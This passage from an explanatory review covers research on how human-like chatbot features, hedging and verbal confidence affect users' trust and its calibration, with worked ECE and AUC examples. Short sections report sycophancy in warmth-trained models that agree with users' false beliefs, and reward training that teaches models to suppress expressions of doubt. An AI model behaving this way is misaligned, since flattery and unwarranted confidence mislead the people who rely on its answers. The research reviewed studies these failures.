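For Study 2, the researchers built the cues that people had mentioned into the chatbot. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) and varied two sets of features independently:

- Human-like design meant a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone with emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The plain alternative had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies of steady length.
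- Sociability meant warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and a personality that adapted to the user's style. The alternative was factual and kept to the task.

About 600 people used each of the four resulting versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the version with both sets of features 0.386 points more humanlike than the version with neither (95 per cent confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone 0.181, so the two effects add up. The combined effect is real but modest, at about 0.32 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistic), partly because even the plainest version ran on a model that was good at social conversation.

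The researchers measured behavioural trust with the trust game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one (d = 0.002, where d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations).

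A difference can be non-significant because the experiment was too small to detect it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore also tested whether the difference was negligible, and ruled out effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction. Bayes factors for the comparisons favoured no difference by between 12 to 1 and 35 to 1. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. Engagement did rise, with people sending more messages to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25). Some of this increase may be mechanical, since a chatbot's follow-up questions invite replies and the human-like versions also wrote more themselves.

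The researchers think the reason is that the human-like features did not change how people saw the chatbot's abilities. Seven of the ten ratings rose significantly, but those for intelligence, competence and consciousness did not. In their view, people trust a system when they think it can help them and shares their goals, and an emoji gives people little evidence of either.

The game may also have been poorly suited to detecting an effect. Participants read that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, and anyone who believed this would expect little money back, whatever the chatbot's name. The game also tests whether people expect fairness, while accepting advice depends on whether they expect it to be correct, so someone might refuse to lend a chatbot money and still believe what it says about medication.

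### Brazil and Japan

According to the paper's abstract, the human-like features made the chatbot seem more human in all the countries. In the country-level results, the version with both sets of features had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This doesn't show that people in the last three countries responded differently. With about 100 people per version in each country, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations would reach significance only about six times in ten, so significant results in three of six countries would be unsurprising even if the effect were the same everywhere.

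The best-known contrast in the results, between Brazil and Japan, needs the same caution. Brazilians who talked to human-like versions reported more trust and were more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who talked to the version with human-like design but without sociability reported less trust and were less inclined to do either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are familiar with humanlike machines expect more of them and notice when the manner is inauthentic. That is possible, but the pattern itself may be due to chance. The researchers estimated six outcomes for three versions in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

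The researchers call these country results exploratory and say the results do not support definitive conclusions about any country. In the abstract, however, they make a stronger claim, calling the effects "culturally contingent". They had also written an analysis plan for Study 2, but because of an upload error they did not register it before collecting data.

### Chats without right or wrong advice

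Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that, in everyday conversations, human-like design did not produce the over-trust that ethicists had predicted. Their experiments cannot establish this, because whether people trust a system too much depends on how reliable it is. Participants were not given a mix of right and wrong answers to accept or reject, so the study has no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. One question asked whether participants trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, but the researchers did not compare participants' answers with the information's actual accuracy.

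Calibration could therefore have changed even though average trust did not. For example, a friendly manner could have led people to accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

The chats were also short and casual, and the researchers expect that results could differ for medical or financial advice, spoken conversation, and use over months. GPT-4o is now an old model, although findings about the effect of an emoji or a name probably stay valid longer than findings about a model's accuracy. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells conversational AI, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. They state that the company had no role in the study.

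### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a voice. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter followed a script that explained the car's features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered nearly the same script.

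People rated the car after about six minutes of driving, then drove a second course. Near the end, another vehicle pulled out and hit every driver but one, in a crash the researchers had made practically unavoidable. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that drivers who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they measured how much each driver's heart rate rose and had 42 students rate from videos how startled the drivers looked. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

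| Measure | Self-driving car compared with normal car | Iris compared with unnamed self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mental capacities | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.98 | about 0.3, not significant |
| Calmness after the crash | not significant | 0.68 |
| Overall trust | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The study's main result, an effect of 0.48 on overall trust, combines two measures that gave very different results. People reported far more trust in the self-driving car than in the normal one, but they were no calmer in it when it crashed. With Iris, the clear difference was in calmness. If calmness after a crash measures trust, it is odd that people were no calmer in a car they reported trusting so much more. Drivers of the normal car may have trusted themselves instead, which would make that comparison less clear. A pleasant voice could also calm people without changing what they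 believe about the car. The researchers measured how long drivers looked away from the road, which is closer to reliance, but people in all the groups hardly looked away.

The measure of human likeness is also a problem because it partly measures whether people thought the car was competent. People rated the car's intelligence and its ability to sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route, all of which matter for driving. Waytz and colleagues report that perceived human likeness statistically explains the link between the type of car and trust, but this may largely reflect that people trust cars they consider capable.

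The car made no mistakes of its own that a careful driver could have caught, so this study did not test calibration either. Carmakers had a commercial interest in raising trust. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says a General Motors grant supported the research and carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over control.

Drivers also blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.44). This was reasonable, since the other driver had caused the crash. But if people are equally forgiving when the system is at fault, a human-like manner could keep them from learning from its errors.

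### Advisers that get worse

De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of forgiveness in *Almost Human*. (Ewart de Visser is not the Visser who helped develop HATEM.) In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, a human-like avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. People lost trust more slowly in the more human agents, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to make mistakes, so a computer's error surprises them more.

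This "resilience" is an advantage if the system's fault is temporary, because people won't abandon a good system over a brief run of errors. But if the advice has become permanently worse, calibrated trust should fall with it, and a slower decline means more overreliance. When advice is always wrong, users should accept none of it, and any remaining trust does harm. Of the experiments that favour human likeness, this one comes closest to testing calibration, because reliability changed and we know which way trust should have moved. Its result counts against human-like agents in that setting.

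The effect may also be less dependable than it seemed. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tested the idea again with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. Each was right 100, 67.5, 50 and then 0 per cent of the time as the experiment went on. Trust declined differently for different agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Each agent gave recommendations for only about six words at each level of reliability, so the study could have missed a small effect.

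### What the meta-analyses add

Across many experiments, human likeness has a small average effect, with large differences between technologies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of the Inclusion and Realism of Human-Like Faces…* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) combined 25 studies that compared interfaces with and without a human-like face. Adding a face explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in results, or a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. It affected people's answers in questionnaires and interviews more than behaviour such as task performance and memory.

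Later meta-analyses disagree about the effect of human likeness on trust in particular, with a positive effect for robots but no significant one for automated vehicles. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites another meta-analysis, of 65 articles on trust in AI, which lists human likeness and the system's performance among the factors associated with trust. An average across such studies measures how much people trusted, but not whether the extra trust went to systems or answers that deserved it.

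### Outcome, information or task

The results may conflict partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Human likeness often affects questionnaire answers more than behaviour, as Yee and colleagues found, and the ten-country study's most direct test measured behaviour. But Waytz and colleagues found the opposite, with a clear effect on bodily reactions and none on self-reports, so the difference between self-reports and behaviour can't explain all the results.

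A system's appearance seems to matter little when the outcome measured is close to accepting the system's claims. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with false details, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or like a mixture of the two, and in two experiments its looks made no difference to how far the false details misled people. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians with a robot's advice. People trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen, and in a second experiment they trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one.

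An agent's attractiveness may affect trust more than its human likeness does. In *Brains or Beauty* (2017), people used virtual agents to answer search questions, and an agent's attractiveness affected how accurate and trustworthy they thought it was more than its reliability did. If the result holds up, their trust was clearly miscalibrated, because attractiveness has nothing to do with accuracy.

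The information in Iris's voice could also explain part of the disagreement. According to HATEM, a voice helps if it tells people something about coming errors. But drivers of the unnamed car heard nearly the same script from the experimenter, so they should have been able to predict events equally well. When Iris announced an event, though, the car seemed to have sensed it, while the experimenter's announcements gave no evidence of what the car could sense. Drivers therefore had some reason to conclude that Iris was more capable, although the researchers had recorded her lines in advance. Alex's emojis gave users of the chatbot no similar reason, and their ratings of its competence stayed the same.

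This reading partly reconciles the two studies, since human-like features may raise trust when people take them as evidence of ability, whether or not they are. It also exposes a gap in HATEM, because a staged announcement can raise trust without helping anyone foresee an error. A proper test would need one car whose voice makes accurate announcements and another whose equally human voice makes empty small talk.

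The task may also matter. People riding in a car depend on the system, even in a simulator, while people chatting about food have nothing at stake. If stakes explain the difference, human-like cues should raise trust in an assistant that gives advice about money or science.

### Experiments with decision aids and assistants in 2026

Human-like features did not significantly change trust in a financial chatbot in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026). The researchers had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings, and varied its picture (a computer or a man's photo), its name ("bot#156" or "David") and its tone in every combination. The friendly tone raised perceived human likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised it by 0.20 points, which was of borderline statistical significance, and the name made no difference. No combination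 significantly changed either cognitive trust (belief in the adviser's competence and reliability) or affective trust (based on its apparent warmth and goodwill).

The paper nevertheless says that human likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. Its evidence is that people who found the chatbot more human also trusted it more (the correlations were 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust). But the researchers did not control how human each person found it. Someone who generally likes chatbots may give high ratings on both scales, and trusting an adviser may itself make it seem more human.

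Perceived human likeness may still raise trust, even though the experiment found no effect on trust. The friendly tone shifted perceived human likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.59 were entirely causal, affective trust would rise by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would miss that effect more often than not. Whether or not human likeness raises trust, changing a chatbot's name, photo and tone appears to do very little to trust. The participants also did not have to invest any money and did not find out whether the recommendation was good.

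*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) also found that a human-like chatbot made users feel more connected to it without raising their trust. In one of its experiments, 868 people in Germany asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a chip icon and gave concise, factual replies. Kai's users felt a stronger personal connection, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Their trust was 0.15 points lower, but the differences in trust and credibility were not statistically significant.

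The researchers' analysis suggests that two opposing tendencies cancelled out. Kai made more people feel that someone was there, and people who felt this trusted the chatbot more. But with this feeling held constant, people trusted Kai slightly less than InfoBot. Perhaps people find a warm adviser pleasant but expect a dry one to be accurate. As in the finance study, the analysis rests partly on correlations, so it doesn't prove that the tendencies cancelled out.

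In their other experiment, 862 people read an article about a medical chatbot. Words such as "precision" and "objectivity" raised trust in the chatbot by 0.48 points compared with an article that had neither kind of wording. This increase held when the article stressed the risks of AI, but the estimated benefit disappeared when it stressed progress. Data quality is a concern in both experiments. The researchers originally planned to exclude people who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three quarters of their participants, so they relaxed the rule before they analysed the data.

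More intimate behaviour can lower trust. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 short conversations in which a chatbot validated the user's feelings, claimed emotions or a family of its own, called the user "my darling", or did none of these things. Their 628 American raters had less cognitive trust in the companionable chatbots than in the neutral ones (an estimated effect of −0.13). So did 3,646 raters in Britain, India, Nigeria and the United States (−0.04), who also found the companionable chatbots less human. Claims of a relationship with the user had the most consistent negative effect.

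The raters only read the conversations, and terms of endearment probably seem stranger in someone else's chat than in one's own. Still, the drop in perceived human likeness is a useful warning that a behaviour designers call human-like may not strike users that way. Anthis and colleagues also found no significant differences between the four countries in how people reacted to the behaviours, although general levels of trust differed a lot. This doesn't contradict the results for Brazil and Japan, which were not in the sample, but it gives no support to the idea that reactions to human-like chatbots depend strongly on culture. (Díaz worked on both studies.)

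A study by Mao and colleagues may help explain why warmth and trust in answers don't always go together. In July 2026, they showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a Reddit discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. They varied how many functions the assistant displayed and whether it gave a reason for its output, but not how human it was, so their findings about human likeness are correlations. Among people who considered the assistant equally intelligent, those who found it more human rated it as more benevolent, but not as noticeably more able or more honest.

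A human manner may therefore mainly affect what people think of a system's intentions. That could matter a great deal for a companion, but people who want advice on vaccines or investments need to know whether a particular answer is correct, and they can't judge that from the system's intentions.

### When warmth makes the answers worse

All these experiments assume that making a system more human-like does not make its answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, showed that this assumption can fail. They trained five language models to reply more warmly and tested them on factual questions, medical questions and questions about conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were about 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original versions. The warm models were also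 more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Models trained in the same way to be cold did not deteriorate like this, so the warmth seems to be responsible rather than the extra training itself.

The researchers tested models, not users, so they did not measure trust. But if people trust the warm model as much as the original, their trust is now too high. User A from the earlier example accepts 90 per cent of all advice and is right 60 per cent of the time alone. With a system that is right about 70 questions in 100, A accepts 27 wrong answers and gets 69 questions right. If warmth training lowers the system's accuracy to 60 per cent and A still accepts 90 per cent of its advice, A accepts 36 wrong answers and gets 60 questions right, the same as without help. An experiment that measured only trust would not detect this drop in correct answers.

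Users could protect themselves if they noticed the decline in accuracy, but most are more likely to find a warm manner reassuring or to ignore it. A well-informed user would treat it as a reason for caution, because in these models warmth goes with lower accuracy. The models also kept their scores on standard benchmarks, so users would not necessarily learn of the decline from a published accuracy figure.

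Agreeing with users' false beliefs does further damage, because it removes the disagreements that prompt them to think again. With the original system, a user who always picked the right answer when either they or the system had it could get 88 questions right, because both were wrong about only 12. Suppose the warm model's 10 extra errors all come from agreeing with the user's wrong answers. Both are then wrong about 22 questions, and the best possible score drops to 78.

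## "I'm not sure, but": doubt expressed in medical search answers

A hedge, unlike a chatbot's name or friendly tone, can show users which answers need checking. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect people who look up medical facts with an AI search engine. They placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. People who saw first-person hedges still got more questions right than people who saw none.

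### Eight questions and four groups

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. In September 2023 they recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They kept 404 of 656 responses after removing bots and careless participants under preset rules. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug spironolactone for acne (it has not). Participants could use any resource, including a web search, and did not find out during the task whether they were right.

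Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, took the answers' text and links from the company's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. They chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

- The group without AI (114 people) saw only the questions.
- The group without hedges (104 people) saw answers that began with "Yes" or "No".
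- In the first-person group (92 people), half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" or "I'm not certain, but I would guess".
- In the impersonal group (94 people), half the answers began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

People who had the AI saw its answer from the start, so the group without AI provides a baseline for agreement. That group gave the same answer as the AI 58.4 per cent of the time without seeing its answers.

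| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4%* | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2%* | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |
| Correct where the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
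| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Did their own web search | 92.9%* | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57* | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Intention to rely on the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |
| Perceived human likeness (1–5) | – | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without hedges. The percentages are estimates from statistical models, so the overall accuracy is not exactly the average of the two rows below it. Those two rows come from an exploratory analysis that Kim and colleagues had not planned.

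Access to the AI made people slower and less accurate. Its answers were right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Almost everyone without the AI searched the web, while fewer than a fifth of those who saw its unhedged answers did. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved most results in the same direction, but no difference from the unhedged group was statistically significant.

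It is harder to tell how much participants used the sources. They said they had based 64 to 72 per cent of their answers on reading the AI's linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 people never clicked one. One participant explained that a link title that agreed with the AI was enough.

### Doubt that carried no information

The AI's hedges did not reflect trouble with particular questions, although more than half of the people who saw them (102 of 186) thought they did. That belief would be reasonable with a real system. People could not have used the hedges to tell which answers were wrong, so the gain in accuracy must have come from how they responded to expressions of doubt.

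A rough test using the accuracy figures suggests that first-person hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as making them more cautious about wrong answers. People who saw no hedges accepted 88.5 per cent of the right answers and 67 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.76. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 52 per cent of the wrong answers. If they had only become less willing to accept answers in general, they would also have accepted fewer right answers, about 79 per cent. They accepted 90 per cent, for a d′ of about 1.24. With impersonal hedges, d′ was about 0.96.

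People in the first-person group seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hedges did not show which answers were wrong, so they probably found out by checking. People who worked without the AI found out the facts for themselves, and they separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a d′ of about 1.15. The hedges may have made the first-person group roughly as careful. More of its members said they had searched the web or read the linked sources, but these differences between groups were not significant. The d′ figures are approximate because they come from group averages over only eight questions.

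This is hard to reconcile with HATEM's broad claim that a feature improves calibration only by helping people predict errors. A random hedge doesn't help people predict errors, but it can still improve calibration if it prompts them to look for evidence and they have a way to find it. In the periscope experiment, a random questioning tone did not improve d′, perhaps because students had only a picture to check and no search engine.

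Comparing hedged with unhedged answers inside each group gives a less favourable picture.

| | First-person: unhedged | First-person: hedged | Impersonal: unhedged | Impersonal: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 92.9% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| d′ (calculated from these shares) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct, all questions | 73.6% | 75.7% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
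| Did their own web search | 23.0% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.84 | 2.23 |

People accepted hedged answers less often, whether the answers were right or wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) apparently refer to this experiment when they write that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That fairly describes the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers, but in the comparison between groups, accuracy rose by nine percentage points.

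The two comparisons differ because the first-person group also did better on answers that had no hedge. Its members accepted 56 per cent of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge. First-person hedges may therefore have worked more by reminding people every few questions that the system could be wrong than by flagging particular answers. A general disclaimer is meant to give the same reminder, and all three groups with the AI had read one before they began.

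### What the caution cost

People shown either kind of hedge accepted at least as many of the AI's right answers as people shown no hedges. Within groups, however, a first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by about 4 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 8. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by about 12 points and of wrong answers by about 15.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment right and wrong answers were equally common, which favours hedging. If people reacted in the same way to a better system, random first-person hedges would lower their accuracy on the hedged answers once the system was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57 per cent. With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, random hedging would cause far more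 errors than it prevented.

People might also stop using a system that hedges often. First-person hedges lowered participants' intention to rely on the AI from 3.25 to 2.91, although their ratings of its competence, honesty and good intentions did not change significantly. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Because the system was wrong half the time, being less willing to rely on it was an improvement, but the same reaction to an accurate system would be underreliance.

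### Human, or merely noticed?

Perceived human likeness, averaged over four scales such as fake to natural, was practically the same in all three groups. On the scale from machinelike to humanlike, the averages were 2.89 without hedges, 3.02 with first-person hedges and 2.99 with impersonal ones. The ratings therefore do not support the explanation that first-person hedges worked by making the system seem more like a person whose doubts deserve attention. However, Kim and colleagues caution that people can treat machines socially without being aware of it, and a questionnaire would not detect this.

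The first-person wording does not appear to have been much more noticeable than the impersonal wording. At the end, 90.2 per cent of the first-person group and 88.3 per cent of the impersonal group said they had noticed the system's expressions of uncertainty. The question quoted an example, which made it easy to say yes, and people who remembered some hedges may still have missed several others.

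The first-person form may not have worked better than the impersonal one. The two hedged groups differed significantly only in their intention to rely on the system. Their difference in accuracy, 72.8 against 67.9 per cent, was not significant. For individual answers, the impersonal hedge instead had the larger effect, reducing agreement by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the first-person hedge.

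If the difference is real, the meaning of the words may explain it. "I'm not sure" suggests that the system lacks knowledge, while "It's not clear" suggests that the medical evidence is uncertain. In the first-person group, 20.7 per cent of people attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5 against 41.3 per cent). People have more reason to look elsewhere if they think the system is weak than if they think nobody knows the answer.

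The phrases also differed in strength. Some first-person hedges included "I would guess", while every impersonal one continued with "it seems like", which sounds less doubtful. Both kinds of hedge also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No". One question asked whether the drug dupilumab was approved for asthma before it was approved for a sinus condition. The unhedged answer began with "No", but readers of the hedged versions had to work this out from two dates. Some of the apparent effect of doubt may therefore come from the missing "Yes" or "No".

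### How people read a phrase

Kim's participants still agreed with more than 70 per cent of hedged answers, but players in a trivia game rarely relied on answers with similar phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Players chose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90 per cent of the time and on doubtful ones about 10 per cent.

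The results of the two experiments probably differ so much because the players had only the phrase to go on, and looking something up later took no effort. In the medical experiment, the hedge was followed by a paragraph of fluent detail and a list of links. The game shows how people understand the words, but a hedge probably changes behaviour less when there is an answer to read.

Players also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90 per cent of the time. People therefore seem to treat an answer without a hedge as confident. A system that hedges too rarely misleads them even if it never claims to be certain.

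The meaning of a phrase also depends on its setting. In a follow-up, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, used the same game in three experiments with 50 people each:

- **The system's usual confidence.** People relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when the system's other answers sounded doubtful than when they sounded certain. "I'm pretty sure" seems to stand out as confident in a system that is usually unsure.
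- **The subject.** People relied on doubtful phrases 14.6 per cent of the time in college mathematics but 6.2 per cent in philosophy, perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation.
- **Greetings.** Opening with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7 percentage points on average.

The greetings made the system seem much warmer, which is one aspect of human-like presentation, but changed reliance only slightly. One greeting, an offer of assistance, raised reliance by 1.7 points even though it made the system seem less human. People who found the greeting system more competent relied on it more, and perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth or human likeness did. This is a correlation, and the players never saw an answer that could have shown how competent the system was. For the same reason, the Rel-A.I. studies measure how readily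 people rely on a phrase but cannot be used to calculate d′.

People also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked paid workers to rate the confidence of 10,000 AI-written sentences from 0 to 100. They collected 50,000 ratings and kept only about a quarter, discarding those too far from the average of the workers who had followed the instructions most carefully. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but Tao and colleagues accept that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is" to mean 30 per cent confidence and another 70. Designers therefore cannot know exactly how much doubt a hedge will convey.

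### When models hedge

The language models of 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked to. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine of them, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. When the prompt didn't ask for it, only about 5 per cent of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When it did, the models used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones. Confident answers were more likely to be right than doubtful ones (53 per cent against 32 per cent), but almost half of them were still wrong.

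Zhou and colleagues traced the reluctance to a common stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. They tested an open reward model on answers with different openings. On average, it scored plain statements at 4.03, confident ones at 0.82 and doubtful ones at −1.86. A language model trained to raise such scores learns to avoid expressing doubt.

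Those models are long out of date, and results have since become more varied. In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested newer models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. They converted each answer's wording into a confidence score, counting refusals to answer as zero confidence. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the wording is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

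| Model | Given only the question | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Without instructions, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick produced hedges that were about as informative as random ones, like those of Kim's fictional system. A simple instruction improved Claude Sonnet 4's hedging a great deal and GPT-5's hardly at all. GPT-5 had some information about its errors, since it scored 0.72 when asked for its confidence as a number, but its ordinary wording conveyed little of this. The results also depend on the questions: without the instruction, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 0.76 to 0.54 on another set, which it answered more accurately.

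Newer models still had the habit in 2026. Poelitz and colleagues studied GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in a puzzle game where a person describes a piece and the AI picks one and places it. Only the AI can see the pieces. The error rate reached 77 per cent with the vaguest descriptions, yet the models asked for clarification after only 3.5 per cent (GPT-4.1) to 16.7 per cent (GPT-5) of instructions. GPT-5.5 asked no more often than GPT-5.

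The researchers then had 210 people judge recorded moves without playing the game. With the AI's usual messages and no view of the board, people accepted 78 per cent of wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. In another version, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and hedged only the wrong moves. People accepted 36 per cent of wrong moves and 74 per cent of right ones, and d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 1.0. Part of that improvement came from the descriptions, which let people compare the piece with the one they wanted.

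In a more realistic version, the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, which barely separated right moves from wrong ones (an AUROC of about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges but made no better decisions. Kim's hedges were no better at marking wrong answers, yet the group that saw first-person hedges improved. This may be because her participants could search the web when in doubt, while people judging the puzzle could not look at the board.

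## Matching an assistant's wording to its actual confidence

Random hedges can make people more careful, but wording can show them which answers to doubt only if it follows something that differs between right and wrong answers. One candidate is the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer, which chatbot users normally don't see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach readers, and how much of it better wording could pass on. (The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in January 2025.)

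### Measuring the model's confidence and the reader's

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If C had the highest probability, at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46 per cent. Short-answer questions have no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

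The researchers used three models that are now old and chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 exam questions from the MMLU collection, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o) answered 336 trivia questions.

To measure people's confidence in the same answers, the researchers asked 122 Americans to read 40 questions each, with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge largely by the text.

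### Calibration error and AUC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

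Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, while conf and acc are the bin's average confidence and its share of right answers. Suppose someone rates 100 answers and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
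| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. Average confidence is 69 per cent and overall accuracy is 63 per cent, a difference of only 6 points, because underconfidence in the third bin partly offsets overconfidence in the first. ECE ignores the direction of each difference, so the two don't offset each other in the 0.14 figure.

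Discrimination needs a separate measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the same as the AUROC that Tao and colleagues used for hedges. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The 63 right and 37 wrong answers in the example form 2,331 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 950 of them and the same confidence in 841, so the AUC is about 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

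If the person had said 70, 60 and 50 per cent instead of 90, 60 and 30, the calibration error would be zero, but the AUC would still be 0.59 because the order of the answers would be the same. Someone who said 63 per cent every time would also have no calibration error, but their AUC would be 0.5. User C's trust is like this, right on average but useless for finding errors. A designer can correct poor calibration by relabelling the scale, but this can't improve discrimination if the order stays the same.

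### What readers missed

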